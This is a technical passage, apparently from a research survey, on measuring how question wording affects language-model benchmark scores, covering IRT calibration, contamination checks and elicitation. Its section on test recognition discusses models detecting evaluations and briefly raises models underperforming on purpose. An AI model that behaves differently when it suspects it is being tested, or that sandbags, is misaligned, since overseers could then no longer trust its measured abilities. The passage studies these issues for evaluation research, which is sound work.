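The same argument holds exactly on the log-odds scale. If an evaluator adds 1 to every severity and subtracts 1 from every difficulty, θ − b − c stays the same for every answer, so no data can distinguish the two sets of values. The evaluator therefore has to choose a convention. One convention sets the severity of a chosen wording, called the anchor, to zero. Another makes the severities sum to zero. If three wordings have severities of 0, 0.4 and 1.1 under the first convention, they have severities of −0.5, −0.1 and 0.6 under the second, and the differences between them stay the same.

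An anchor wording keeps the scale fixed when the evaluator adds new wordings, but an error in measuring the anchor shifts every other severity. Requiring the severities to add up to zero makes the scale less dependent on any one measurement, but every severity then shifts when the set of wordings changes. Abilities and difficulties also need a zero point, commonly the average ability of the reference panel.

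Anchor items can similarly put models that took different tests on one scale. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) compared students who took AI-generated exams with students who answered questions from standardized tests, using both groups' answers to a pre-test as anchors to put them on one ability scale. Suppose an evaluator fits two language-model tests separately, and the items they share have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the first and −0.3 in the second. Adding 0.5 to every ability and difficulty in the second test puts the two on the same scale, provided the shared items are equally hard for both groups of models.

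### The calibration procedure

No published protocol covers the calibration of wordings from start to finish. The following steps adapt methods that researchers have mostly used for items.

1. Choose a reference panel with a wide range of abilities and developers. Leave out the models used to search for wordings and those the evaluator wants to compare.
2. Run a connected design, in which shared items link all the wordings. For example, give every panel model each item in the anchor wording and in four others drawn from a pool of 20.
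3. Estimate all the abilities, difficulties and severities together. For the Rasch version, this is a logistic regression with one term for each model, item and wording.
4. Check how well the estimates predict answers that the fit didn't use.
5. Discard defective wordings, and flag valid ones that don't fit.
6. Group the remaining wordings into severity bands.
7. Test the severities on models, and preferably whole model families, that weren't in the panel.

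Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, assembled an unusually large panel of 114 models from 2023 to 2026, ranging from an open model with 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems. They chose the models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8, since near-duplicates add little information. They also dropped the 8% of items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items can't help rank models and their difficulty has no finite estimate.

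A design fails to connect if, for example, half the items appear only in wording A and the other half only in wording B. If A's items have a lower success rate, either the items are harder or the wording is more severe, and we can't tell which from the data. Presenting every item in the anchor wording as well solves this. With 300 items, 30 models and five wordings per item, the design in step 2 takes 45,000 calls, and each of the 20 non-anchor wordings gets 1,800 answers on 60 items. The random error in each severity would be around 0.07. If the wording's effect also varies between items with a standard deviation of 1, using only 60 items adds an error of 0.13, and adding more models wouldn't reduce it.

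Severity bands have no standard limits. The table shows what three possible limits would mean for models with different success rates on an item in the anchor wording.

| Severity | Model at 50% | Model at 80% | Model at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 76% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 65% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 47% | 81% |

An evaluator could call a wording mild if its severity is at most 0.25, moderate if it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and severe if it is higher. A wording belongs in a band only if its whole margin of error fits there too. Adversarial wordings found separately for each item are hard to place in a band, because with one answer from each of 30 models, the severity of a single wording has a standard error of about 0.6, which is wider than the moderate band. The evaluator can instead pool the wordings that one search method found and report their average severity.

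In the last step, the evaluator measures a new model's ability with the anchor wording only, then predicts its results with the other wordings. If the model has a 90% chance of success on an item with the anchor wording, a wording of severity 1 should lower that to 77%. If the model actually scores 88% on such items with that wording, the wording is much less severe for it than for the panel. Such mismatches are likely as models change, because estimates of difficulty and severity depend on the models that produced them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites this dependence as a difference between item response models and its own approach, which doesn't derive difficulty from a population of models.

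### Finding wordings that don't fit

Infit and outfit are two common checks of how well answers match a Rasch model. *DRIVE-T* (2025), a method for choosing questions that test how well people read charts, uses both to find unusual responses. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the predicted probability of success, then

outfit = average of (y − p)² / (p(1 − p))

infit = sum of (y − p)² / sum of p(1 − p).

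Infit and outfit should both be close to 1, and higher values mean that answers are more erratic than predicted. Outfit is very sensitive to unexpected answers. One failure where the predicted success rate was 95% contributes 19 to the sum, so it raises the average over 20 answers by almost 1. Infit gives such answers less weight.

Predicting hidden answers is a more direct test. Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of their answers and fitted the model to the rest to predict them. The model's log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes and is lower for better predictions, was 0.271. Using only each item's success rate gave 0.339, and using only the overall success rate gave 0.427. The fit was worst on the parts of the benchmarks where their method found the most wrong answer keys.

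The method for finding wrong answer keys could also detect defective rewordings. Stronger models should succeed more often on a sound item, so Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item, one in which success approaches 100% as ability rises and one in which it approaches zero. If the second fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer. Of the top 200 items ranked this way, 95% had a wrong key, excluding items where the best answer was a matter of taste. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgments by assessing other models' arguments for and against each key.

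In the faulty rewording of the pencil item, Mara "gives all but 15 of the pencils to her class". Strong models will answer 15, while weak ones may simply subtract 15 from 84 and match the outdated key of 69. Ordinary averages would only suggest a severe wording, but the higher scores of weak models would reveal the defect. This pattern can also occur on a sound item. The method flagged six of 165 graduate-level science questions whose keys Land and Bikel assumed were correct. On these six, weak models seemed to guess while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong option. A flagged wording therefore needs human review before the evaluator discards it.

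Researchers disagree about what to do with valid data that don't fit the statistical model. *Rating the Raters* follows the Rasch tradition, which requires the data to fit the model. Other users of item response theory add parameters until the model fits the data, commonly including discrimination, a multiplier for how sharply an item separates strong language models from weak ones. The Rasch approach is risky for wordings because discarding every valid wording that affects language models unevenly would make them look more alike than they are. An evaluator who removes such wordings from the scale should still report the results on them.

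### Wordings that are harder for one model family

Differential functioning means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Researchers use the idea to look for bias in exams, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to translated benchmarks. To find wordings that are unusually hard for a model family, the evaluator adds a term d for each combination of wording and family:

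ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b − c − d,

where the values of d for each wording add up to zero across families. Suppose a wording has a severity of 1.2 for family Q and −0.2 for family L, so c is 0.5 and d is 0.7 for Q and −0.7 for L. If a model from each family has a 73% chance with the anchor wording, the Q model falls to 45% and the L model rises to 77%. The average severity of 0.5 predicts 62% for both and describes neither.

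The evaluator can't detect these effects by assuming that the families are equally able. If every wording were harder for family Q, its estimated ability would just be lower, so the comparison needs some wordings that work the same way for every family. One way to find them is to estimate d for all the wordings, re-estimate ability using only the wordings with small values of d, and repeat.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, estimated family effects for the items of five benchmarks, using three rounds and five model families. They split the models into two halves, with no developer or uploader in both, then selected items using one half and scored the models in the other. Of the 20% of items with the largest family effects in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top 20% in the other half, compared with 20% expected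 by chance. Some of the effects were therefore real, but a single analysis would have flagged many items whose effects didn't replicate. Testing flagged wordings on a second group of models would help evaluators catch the same problem.

Zheng and Yang then scored models on the half of the items with the smallest family effects. Overall rankings barely changed, but closely ranked models often switched order. On four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other switched, compared with typically 11% to 25% on random subsets of the same size. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected items reversed no more pairs than random ones. No family gained consistently. Some of the extra reversals also occurred between models of the same family, so family differences don't explain all of them.

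These were effects of items, and effects of wordings could be larger. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "excludes" to "lacks", one Flan-T5 model did much worse and another did much better. A single severity for each wording can't describe opposite effects like these, which can occur even within one model family, so the evaluator should also estimate a separate term for each combination of wording and model.

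Comparing the sizes of these effects shows whether a shared severity is useful. If severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 between wordings and the model-specific effects have a standard deviation of 0.6, severity accounts for only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36), or 20%, of the variation in how models respond to wording. No single severity then usefully describes a wording, and correcting a model's score for the wordings it received could make the score less accurate.

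The evaluator can then estimate the effects separately for each model. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) does something similar for translated questions, giving each question one difficulty across all languages and each model a separate ability in each language. Subtracting a model's log-odds on the same question in two languages cancels the difficulty and leaves the language effect for that model. Another option is a more flexible statistical model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places models and items on a map, and the distance between them changes the predicted chance of success. This can describe two models with different strengths. Adding discrimination alone can't, because a model with higher ability would still have a better predicted chance on every item. However, the map no longer gives one order of difficulty for all models.

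### Estimating the spread of scores for one model

PromptEval (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*) avoids the problem of shared severity by studying one language model at a time. It estimates the whole distribution of a model's accuracy across a large set of templates, including the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, without running every template on every item.

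In its simplest version, the log-odds of success equal a value for the template minus the item's difficulty. The template value combines the model's ability with how easy the template is for that model, so PromptEval can't separate the two. It works as follows:

1. Pick a template that has had the fewest evaluations so far, then an item that has had the fewest and that this template hasn't received. Repeat until the budget runs out.
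2. Fit the template values and item difficulties to all the answers.
3. For each template, keep the observed results and use the fitted model to predict the results on the remaining items.
4. Average the observed and predicted results to get each template's score, then sort the scores.

Suppose a test has 100 items, and a template gets 6 of the 10 observed items right, but those 10 were harder than average. If the fitted model predicts 70% success on the other 90, the template's estimated score is (6 + 63) / 100, or 69%, instead of 60%. The method uses answers with other templates to estimate how hard each item is, and answers to other items to estimate how good each template is. It can also predict similar scores for templates with similar features, such as punctuation or a numerical summary of meaning.

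Without this borrowing, small samples exaggerate the spread of scores across templates. Splitting 1,600 evaluations evenly among 100 templates leaves 16 items for each. Even if every template had a true score of 70%, the observed scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks, using 200 to 1,600 evaluations per task. With 200, around 1% of the full table, most versions of the method estimated the median template score accurately, but estimating the extremes usually took more. For 100 templates on MMLU, they estimated that accurate percentiles require about as many evaluations as running the test twice with a single template. For an average MMLU subject of about 250 questions, that is about 500 evaluations instead of 25,000.

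Another test of PromptEval varied the instructions to a judging model, using 100 prompts to score four chatbots. With about 2% of the possible evaluations, simple averages misestimated the percentiles of the chatbots' win rates by 6.5 to 7.7 points on average. The simplest version of PromptEval reduced this error to between 1.7 and 3.1 points, and a version that used the meaning of the prompts reduced it to between 1.2 and 1.4.

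The estimated extremes need the most caution. PromptEval assumes that a template helps or hurts by the same amount in log-odds on every item. When it uses template features, it also assumes that templates with similar features perform similarly, so it may miss one that fails for an unusual reason. Its percentiles describe only the templates in the pool. Fifteen open models tested on MMLU with 100 templates did not consistently do better on the same ones, which is further evidence against giving each template one severity for all models.

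### Choosing items to suit the model

PromptEval reduces the number of evaluations needed by predicting answers. Another way to reduce it is an adaptive test, which chooses informative items. An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has about an even chance of getting it right. The amount of information is a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success and a is the item's discrimination. With a equal to 1, the information is 0.25 for an item with a 50% chance of success and 0.05 for one with a 95% chance, so it takes about five answers to the easier item to get as much information as one answer to the harder item.

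Jo and Wilson adapted this kind of test to allow for rewording. An adaptive test of this type works as follows:

1. Start with items whose difficulty and discrimination are already known, and with a rough guess at the model's ability.
2. Pick the unused item that gives the most information at the current estimate.
3. Give the model that item in several rewordings, and treat the answers as one cluster because they aren't independent.
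4. Update the ability estimate.
5. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough.

The update adds Σa(y − p) / Σa²p(1 − p) to the current estimate, where y is the share of rewordings answered correctly. Suppose the estimate is 0 and the model has received three items with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. It answered 80%, 70% and 60% of their rewordings correctly, compared with a predicted 50% for each. The update is 0.6 / 0.75, so the new estimate is 0.8. Further updates bring the estimate to about 0.85, where the predicted success rate matches the observed average of 70%.

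Jo and Wilson's test used only 4% to 27% of the items in each task, which reduces the number of calls compared with running every rewording of every item. But it can take more calls than running the full test once with its original wording. With 20 rewordings per question, as in their bias experiments, 4% of the items would take 80% as many calls as that single run, and 27% would take more than five times as many.

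The test also depends on strong assumptions. Someone must first calibrate the items by running many other models on the whole set. The test then treats the calibrated values as exact, so its margin of error leaves out any mistakes in them. The wording effects must average zero over the rewordings, and the items must have roughly the same order of difficulty for the new model as for the earlier ones. If that order differs, a short test is especially affected, because a few items that are unusually hard for one model carry much more weight. An evaluator can check for this problem by also giving some models the full set.

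### When one ability isn't enough

A single ability score may not describe a model that is good at history and bad at algebra. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a separate scale to each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using records of more than 6,500 model entries. They then measured how much of the variation in answers a single dimension explained. The largest dimension explained 64% in high school psychology, nearly 13 times as much as the next, and 26% in abstract algebra, less than twice as much as the next.

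Of 270 high school mathematics items, 121 had an estimated discrimination of zero, which means more able models did no better on them. The models had to choose an answer without writing out their working, so many may have been guessing. An evaluator shouldn't calibrate wordings on such items, because almost any value for a wording's severity would fit the data.

Understanding an awkward wording may also be a separate ability from solving the problem. Under the formula θ − b − c, enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. That suits some tasks, such as recognizing a person by either face or voice, but better arithmetic won't help a model that has misread the question. A wording that causes misreading puts a ceiling on the success rate instead of shifting the log-odds. A ceiling of 80% would lower the two models in the earlier example from 73% to 58% and from 95% to 76%, so the stronger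 one would lose more. A severity of 0.5 would instead lower them to 62% and 92%. High-ability models in the panel therefore help distinguish the two effects.

The method of measurement can also shift ability estimates. Takayama and Shimizu had two sets of records for 22 models, one with the probability of the correct option and the other with whether a generated answer was right. The right-or-wrong records tended to produce higher ability estimates. Treating the most probable option as the model's answer in the probability records removed much of the difference in average scores. Two groups of models are comparable on one scale only if the evaluator collected and scored their answers in the same way.

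### Why the margins of error are often too small

Standard item response models assume that answers are independent once ability, difficulty and severity are known. Answers to variants of the same item break this assumption because they tend to be right or wrong together. Answers to ten variants with a correlation of 0.5 contain as much information about ability as about 1.8 independent answers (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). To account for this, the evaluator can add a random term for each combination of model and item, or use the clustered bootstrap.

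Related models cause a similar problem. Land and Bikel removed near-duplicates but still warned that their 114 models amounted to fewer independent ones, because many share training data and methods. When they tried smaller panels, the share of the top 100 flagged items that had wrong keys fell from 98% with all 114 models to 97% with 57, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. These figures are for finding wrong keys, so they don't give a minimum panel size for measuring severity, but they suggest that a handful of models is too few for judging individual items.

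In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in item difficulty fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Running the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add another model. The number of models also limits how precisely a wording's severity can be estimated. If a wording's effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over nine independent models has a standard error of 0.2. If the nine come from three families whose members respond identically, the standard error is 0.35, however many runs the evaluator adds.

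Searching for severe wordings introduces a further error, because the search tends to pick wordings whose severity the evaluator has overestimated. Suppose 100 candidates have true severities averaging 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each estimate has a random error of 0.25. The highest estimate will typically be about 1.1, but the true severity of that wording will average about 0.6. For a model with an 80% chance of success in the anchor wording, the evaluator would predict a drop of 23 percentage points instead of about 11.

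The evaluator should therefore discard the scores from the search and measure the chosen wordings again. Rerunning the same models removes the error caused by random variation in their answers. It doesn't help if a wording happens to confuse those models in particular, or if they give nearly the same answer every time. If the severity is meant to apply to other models, the evaluator should measure it on models that were not used in the search. A template should also be tested on new items, since it may have scored badly only because it suited the original ones poorly.

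## Ruling out other explanations for a change in score

A severity estimate measures how much a wording lowers scores, but not why. Even after removing defective rewordings and grader errors, an evaluator may find a gap between two wordings that comes from memorized test text, extra work the new wording requires, a poor test setup, or the model recognizing that it is being tested. Each of these can also hide a real wording effect, so an evaluator who finds no gap still has to consider them.

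### Memorized test text

Benchmarks are public, so their questions often end up in training data, which evaluators call contamination. A model that has memorized a question's exact text and answer may succeed on the published wording but fail on a paraphrase, which makes it look sensitive to wording. If what it learned also works for paraphrases, it succeeds on both and seems to have the ability regardless of wording.

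Models can learn specific wordings from very little exposure. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models trained on data with known sentences planted in it, and reports that the models began to prefer a planted sentence to a paraphrase of it after as few as four copies. But a leaked question doesn't always raise a score. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model can memorize a test item without this changing its answer.

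The usual control compares a model's scores on original items, paraphrases and newly written items of equal difficulty. For the item about Mara's pencils, a new item might ask how many eggs are left if a cook buys 9 trays of 8 and breaks 11. A lower score on the paraphrases than on the originals suggests that the model memorized the wording, and a lower score on the new items than on the paraphrases suggests that it memorized the answers.

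In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much memorization a paraphrase can reveal. They trained four models from different families on the published wording of 100 test items, repeating the training with four random seeds. Compared with items left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. Comparing originals with paraphrases would therefore have revealed only the 6-point difference. They estimated that this comparison hides 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. The share may differ for questions that appeared only once or twice early in a model's training, but a small gap between originals and paraphrases is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

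Changing the question so that the old answer becomes wrong can expose some memorization that paraphrases miss. *LastingBench* (2025) did this with reading-comprehension questions, leaving the passage unchanged and checking whether models still gave the original answer. A model that gives the original answer is probably reciting it. A model that gives the new answer may still have memorized the original one, so the test can't rule out memorization.

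A gap between scores on original and paraphrased questions can also have causes other than memorization. All 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, scored 3 to 6 points lower on average across paraphrases than on the original wording. Memorization could explain this, but so could a few faulty paraphrases. The team's human check found 92% to 98% agreement, depending on the data set, that the paraphrase and the original had the same meaning. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, some models scored higher on the paraphrases. *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that rephrasing made eight models lose correct answers more often than gain them, which is equally ambiguous. If memorization were the main cause, older benchmarks should show larger gaps, since they have had more time to leak into training data. *On Robustness and Reliability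 of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found only a weak, statistically insignificant tendency of this kind.

To separate exposure from the ordinary effect of rewriting, Opoku and Banahene split the gap in two:

observed gap = effect of exposure + gap that rewriting alone would cause

To estimate how much rewriting alone changes the score, the paper rewrites private, unpublished items in the same way. The two sets of items may differ, so it also allows for a mismatch of up to ρ points. If the observed gap lies between L and U and the private gap between l and u, the effect of exposure lies between L − u − ρ and U − l + ρ. For example, with an observed gap of 4 to 8 points, a private gap of 1 to 3 and a mismatch of up to 2, the effect lies between −1 and 9 points. This range includes zero, so the evaluator can't claim contamination. The correction can be large, as in a reanalysis the paper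 cites, where uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag than on the originals.

Their audit of five open models, on 200 items each from GSM8K and the science test ARC-Challenge, found no sign that the models did better on the published wording. The upper limit on any such advantage was about 5 points or less for four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, but as high as 21 points for others. Their strict rule for claiming contamination would have detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

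In the ARC part of the audit, they reworded only the questions, so a memorized answer option would still have helped. Rewording the options may lower accuracy for a reason other than memorization. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased only the wrong options of ARC-Easy, and the accuracy of three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters fell by about 12% to 13%. The correct option hadn't changed, so a model that simply recognized it should have been unaffected. These models seem to have been comparing how natural the options sounded.

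New items are the best control for memorized answers, but good results on new items in a benchmark's style may still reflect practice with that style. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trained three models on reworded copies of some items from a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. All three then did better on other MuSR items than models trained without the copies, though in one comparison part of the gap arose because the score of the model trained without them fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Whether such practice inflates the score depends on whether the evaluator's claim is about that type of problem or about reasoning in general.

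### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

The best-known attempt to detect reliance on published problems, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than they typically did on the new versions. *GSM-Symbolic* suggests contamination as one explanation and hypothesizes that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Versions with new numbers have different correct answers, so they are new items rather than paraphrases.

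With only 100 originals, many of the differences could be chance. A model that gets 88 of them right might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 93%. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Testing small groups of models together gave weak evidence of an overall decline.

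The new versions were also harder because they used larger numbers. In the template that the paper prints, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, while the original problem has 62. ICLR Blogposts measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in plain addition and used this to estimate that the model would get every step of that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, but it comes from a single template.

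Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new versions had larger numbers across the whole data set. They re-ran 20 of the open models and fitted a statistical model that let difficulty vary by template. Eight models' scores changed significantly between the original questions and the new versions, but four of those changes were no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers. Five of the eight models showed no significant change with any of four alternative prompts. The paper attributes the change to patterns learned in training only for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B.

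These reanalyses undermine the broad conclusion about reasoning, but they don't show that contamination was absent. An effect can stop being significant without being zero, and 100 originals are too few to detect a moderate effect reliably.

### Extra demands in the new wording

A rewording can add a step to the task even if it keeps the answer and all the information. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested for memorization by describing the people and things in MMLU questions indirectly instead of naming them. The paper assumes that a model relying purely on reasoning would show no drop, but such a model could still score lower if it failed to work out who or what the question meant.

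Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed a method from research on children and tested the same ability in a more and a less demanding form. In two of their four tasks, the more demanding form required models to write the answer, while the less demanding form only required them to give the right option a higher probability than the others. The other two tasks compared asking a model about language with reading its probabilities directly, as Hu and Levy had done. Across 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, models generally did better on the less demanding form, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant in three tasks but not in the fourth, a set of trick questions. In one model tested at several stages of training, abilities could also be detected earlier with the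 less demanding form.

Guessing may explain part of the gap between writing an answer and choosing one, but it doesn't explain the grammar result, because both forms of the question offered two sentences. A wording that adds a demand is therefore likely to hurt weaker models more, and a comparison based on it will exaggerate the difference between models in the ability being tested.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They describe these as changes to the text that leave the difficulty alone, but nearly all of them add a demand:

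| Transformations | What the model has to do before solving |
|---|---|
| "Not not" inserted before adjectives and numbers | Ignore the double negatives |
| Words swapped for opposites or wrapped in symbols (2) | Look up each redefined word |
| Two problems interleaved by line, word or character (3) | Separate them and keep one |
| Sentences, words or letters reversed (3) | Restore the order |
| Text written along a path through a grid (4) | Trace the path |

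For the last 12, the prompt explains the rule and the model has to decode the text. Suppose a model decodes 60% of problems correctly and solves 90% of those it has decoded. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 54%, even though it is no worse at mathematics.

The results fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text snaked through the grid by rows and 65% when by columns. The problems were the same, so the 34-point difference must come from reading the grid. Averaged over all the transformations, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. These figures measure decoding and mathematics together, so they are poor estimates of sensitivity to wording.

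The direct way to control for decoding errors is to have the model decode the text without solving the problem, and score the decoding separately. Golikov and colleagues instead removed the transformations and gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, scoring only the last. The open models still got worse. This suggests that working through earlier problems at length interferes with solving later ones, but it doesn't show how much of the original drop came from decoding.

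Irrelevant information also adds a demand. In another part of *GSM-Symbolic*, adding one irrelevant clause to each problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and this drop, unlike the others, was statistically significant for every model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with newly generated clauses, because the originals were never released, and again found large drops. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 new clauses as truly irrelevant. One rejected clause said that some of a player's baskets were later reviewed and counted as two-pointers, which could reasonably change the total. With the 117 irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which could be chance. A second judging model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so it is uncertain which clauses count as irrelevant, but the drops were still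 indistinguishable from zero. Most of the original effect may therefore have come from ambiguous questions.

### Too little elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through clear instructions, suitable tools and enough room to reason. Poor elicitation can look like inability, or like sensitivity to wording if one wording leads to longer reasoning and the model reaches its token limit. Golikov and colleagues counted every answer that reached 32,000 tokens as a failure. On one of the grid puzzles, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none correctly, so many of its answers probably hit the limit.

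Tools can make a similar difference. When Długosz and colleagues had models write a short program and then ran it, large numbers no longer had a significant effect. The models had apparently been setting up the problems correctly but making arithmetic mistakes.

To compare models fairly, an evaluator can give each one the same tuning effort:

1. Set aside items for tuning that won't appear in the test.
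2. Allow every model the same number of candidate prompts and trial runs, the same tools and the same token limit.
3. Pick the best prompt for each model on the tuning items, then freeze it.
4. Apply the same rewordings to the test items, using each model's chosen prompt.
5. Repeat the test with a higher token limit. If the gap between wordings shrinks, lack of space caused part of it.

Opoku and Banahene announced a check like the last step in advance for their GSM8K audit, and the longer limit didn't change their conclusion.

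Tuning prompts on the test items can raise scores substantially. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which a prompt-tuning method reached 95.3% accuracy when it received feedback on the test items and 73.4% when it didn't. An evaluator who tuned one model's prompts on the test items and another's on separate items could create a gap of over 20 points between equally able models.

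Tuning the prompt can also change which model ranks first. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing prompts for each model significantly changed the rankings. However, it used only two tuning methods, didn't repeat the tuning to see how much the results vary, and kept the models' names confidential. Putting the same effort into tuning each model's prompt doesn't guarantee that all the prompts are tuned equally well, because a tuning method may suit one developer's models better than another's.

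### Recognition of tests

Typos, rows of symbols or stilted phrasing might signal to a model that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the difference between wordings will have little to do with how well it understands them. Claude's refusals in the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* may be a related case, since Golikov and colleagues suspect that the model's safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

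Recent models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). It scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Models released since may well do better.

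The team also applied the kind of tuning described above. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to pick the best combination of up to five questions from a list of 20. In a trial on four models, they checked the chosen questions on other transcripts, since a combination might have scored well by luck. Tuning raised the scores of three models but not GPT-5.4's.

These scores don't show that models notice tests without being asked. The team treats them as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. This also assumes that the models answer honestly. Instead of asking, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but a model may hold this information without using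 it.

Neither result shows whether rewording makes a model more likely to recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, three leading models labelled transcripts from a selection of ordinary benchmarks as tests over 83% of the time, so odd wording could do little to make these more recognizable. An evaluator can check by putting both the original and reworded questions in a plain test format and in a realistic conversation. If the original scores 10 points higher than the rewording in the test format but only 2 points higher in conversation, recognition could explain up to 8 points of the gap, although the conversation's extra length may also have affected the scores. A model could also underperform on purpose, in which case its scores would understate its ability however the question is worded.

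### What different patterns suggest

The table gives invented scores (in percent) for models tested on 500 items of each type. The noisy versions are the original items with typos, and the new items imitate the originals in topic, style and difficulty. Differences of less than about 5 points may be due to chance.

| Original | Paraphrased | Noisy | New | Explanation supported | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
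| 85 | 84 | 83 | 84 | Ability that holds across these wordings | Practice on many problems of the same style |
| 85 | 70 | 77 | 70 | Memorized wording | Paraphrases and new items that are both harder than the originals |
| 85 | 84 | 82 | 68 | Memorized answers that survive rewording | New items that are harder, for example because of larger numbers |
| 85 | 70 | 83 | 84 | Sensitivity to the paraphrases | Defective paraphrases, or paraphrases with extra demands; memorization is unlikely because the new items score as high as the originals |
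| 85 | 84 | 60 | 84 | Difficulty reading noisy text | Questions that the typos made unanswerable, refusals, or answers cut off at the token limit |
| 70 | 82 | 69 | 81 | An awkward or defective original wording | Paraphrases that give away part of the solution, together with new items that are too easy |
| 55 | 54 | 53 | 54 | Low ability, little affected by wording | Too little elicitation, which only tuning on separate items can reveal |

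## How large wording effects are in recent models

The effect of rewording on a recent model's accuracy depends mostly on the kind of rewording. Ordinary paraphrases usually change average accuracy by a few points, and random typos often change it by 5 to 15. The effect of searching for wordings that make the model fail depends on the search's budget and constraints.

The paraphrase figures in the table come from Faghih and colleagues. The figures for typos and filler words come from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which changed one character in 10% of a prompt's words or added fillers such as "um" and "you know". The last row repeats Dubrovsky and colleagues' results for standard attacks on multiple-choice questions.

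| Change | Model and year of release | Fall in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checked paraphrases | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 1 to 4 points, depending on the test |
| Filler words | Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Within 1 point of zero |
| Typos, no reasoning | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 9 points for neighboring keys, 5 for swapped characters |
| Typos, with reasoning | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 15 points for neighboring keys, 9 for swapped characters |
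| Search on each item | Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B (2023–2024) | 8 to 22 points |

A model's result for one kind of prompt change poorly predicts its result for another, as *Brittlebench* showed with typos and paraphrases.

### Flips that cancel in the average

The average can change little even when many individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's answer to the original question with its majority answer across the paraphrases. From their results for GPT-4.1, we can calculate the percentage of items it lost (right originally, wrong by majority) and the percentage it gained (wrong originally, right by majority).

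| Test | Right originally | Lost | Gained | Total flipped | Right in every paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 25.0 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 58.5 |
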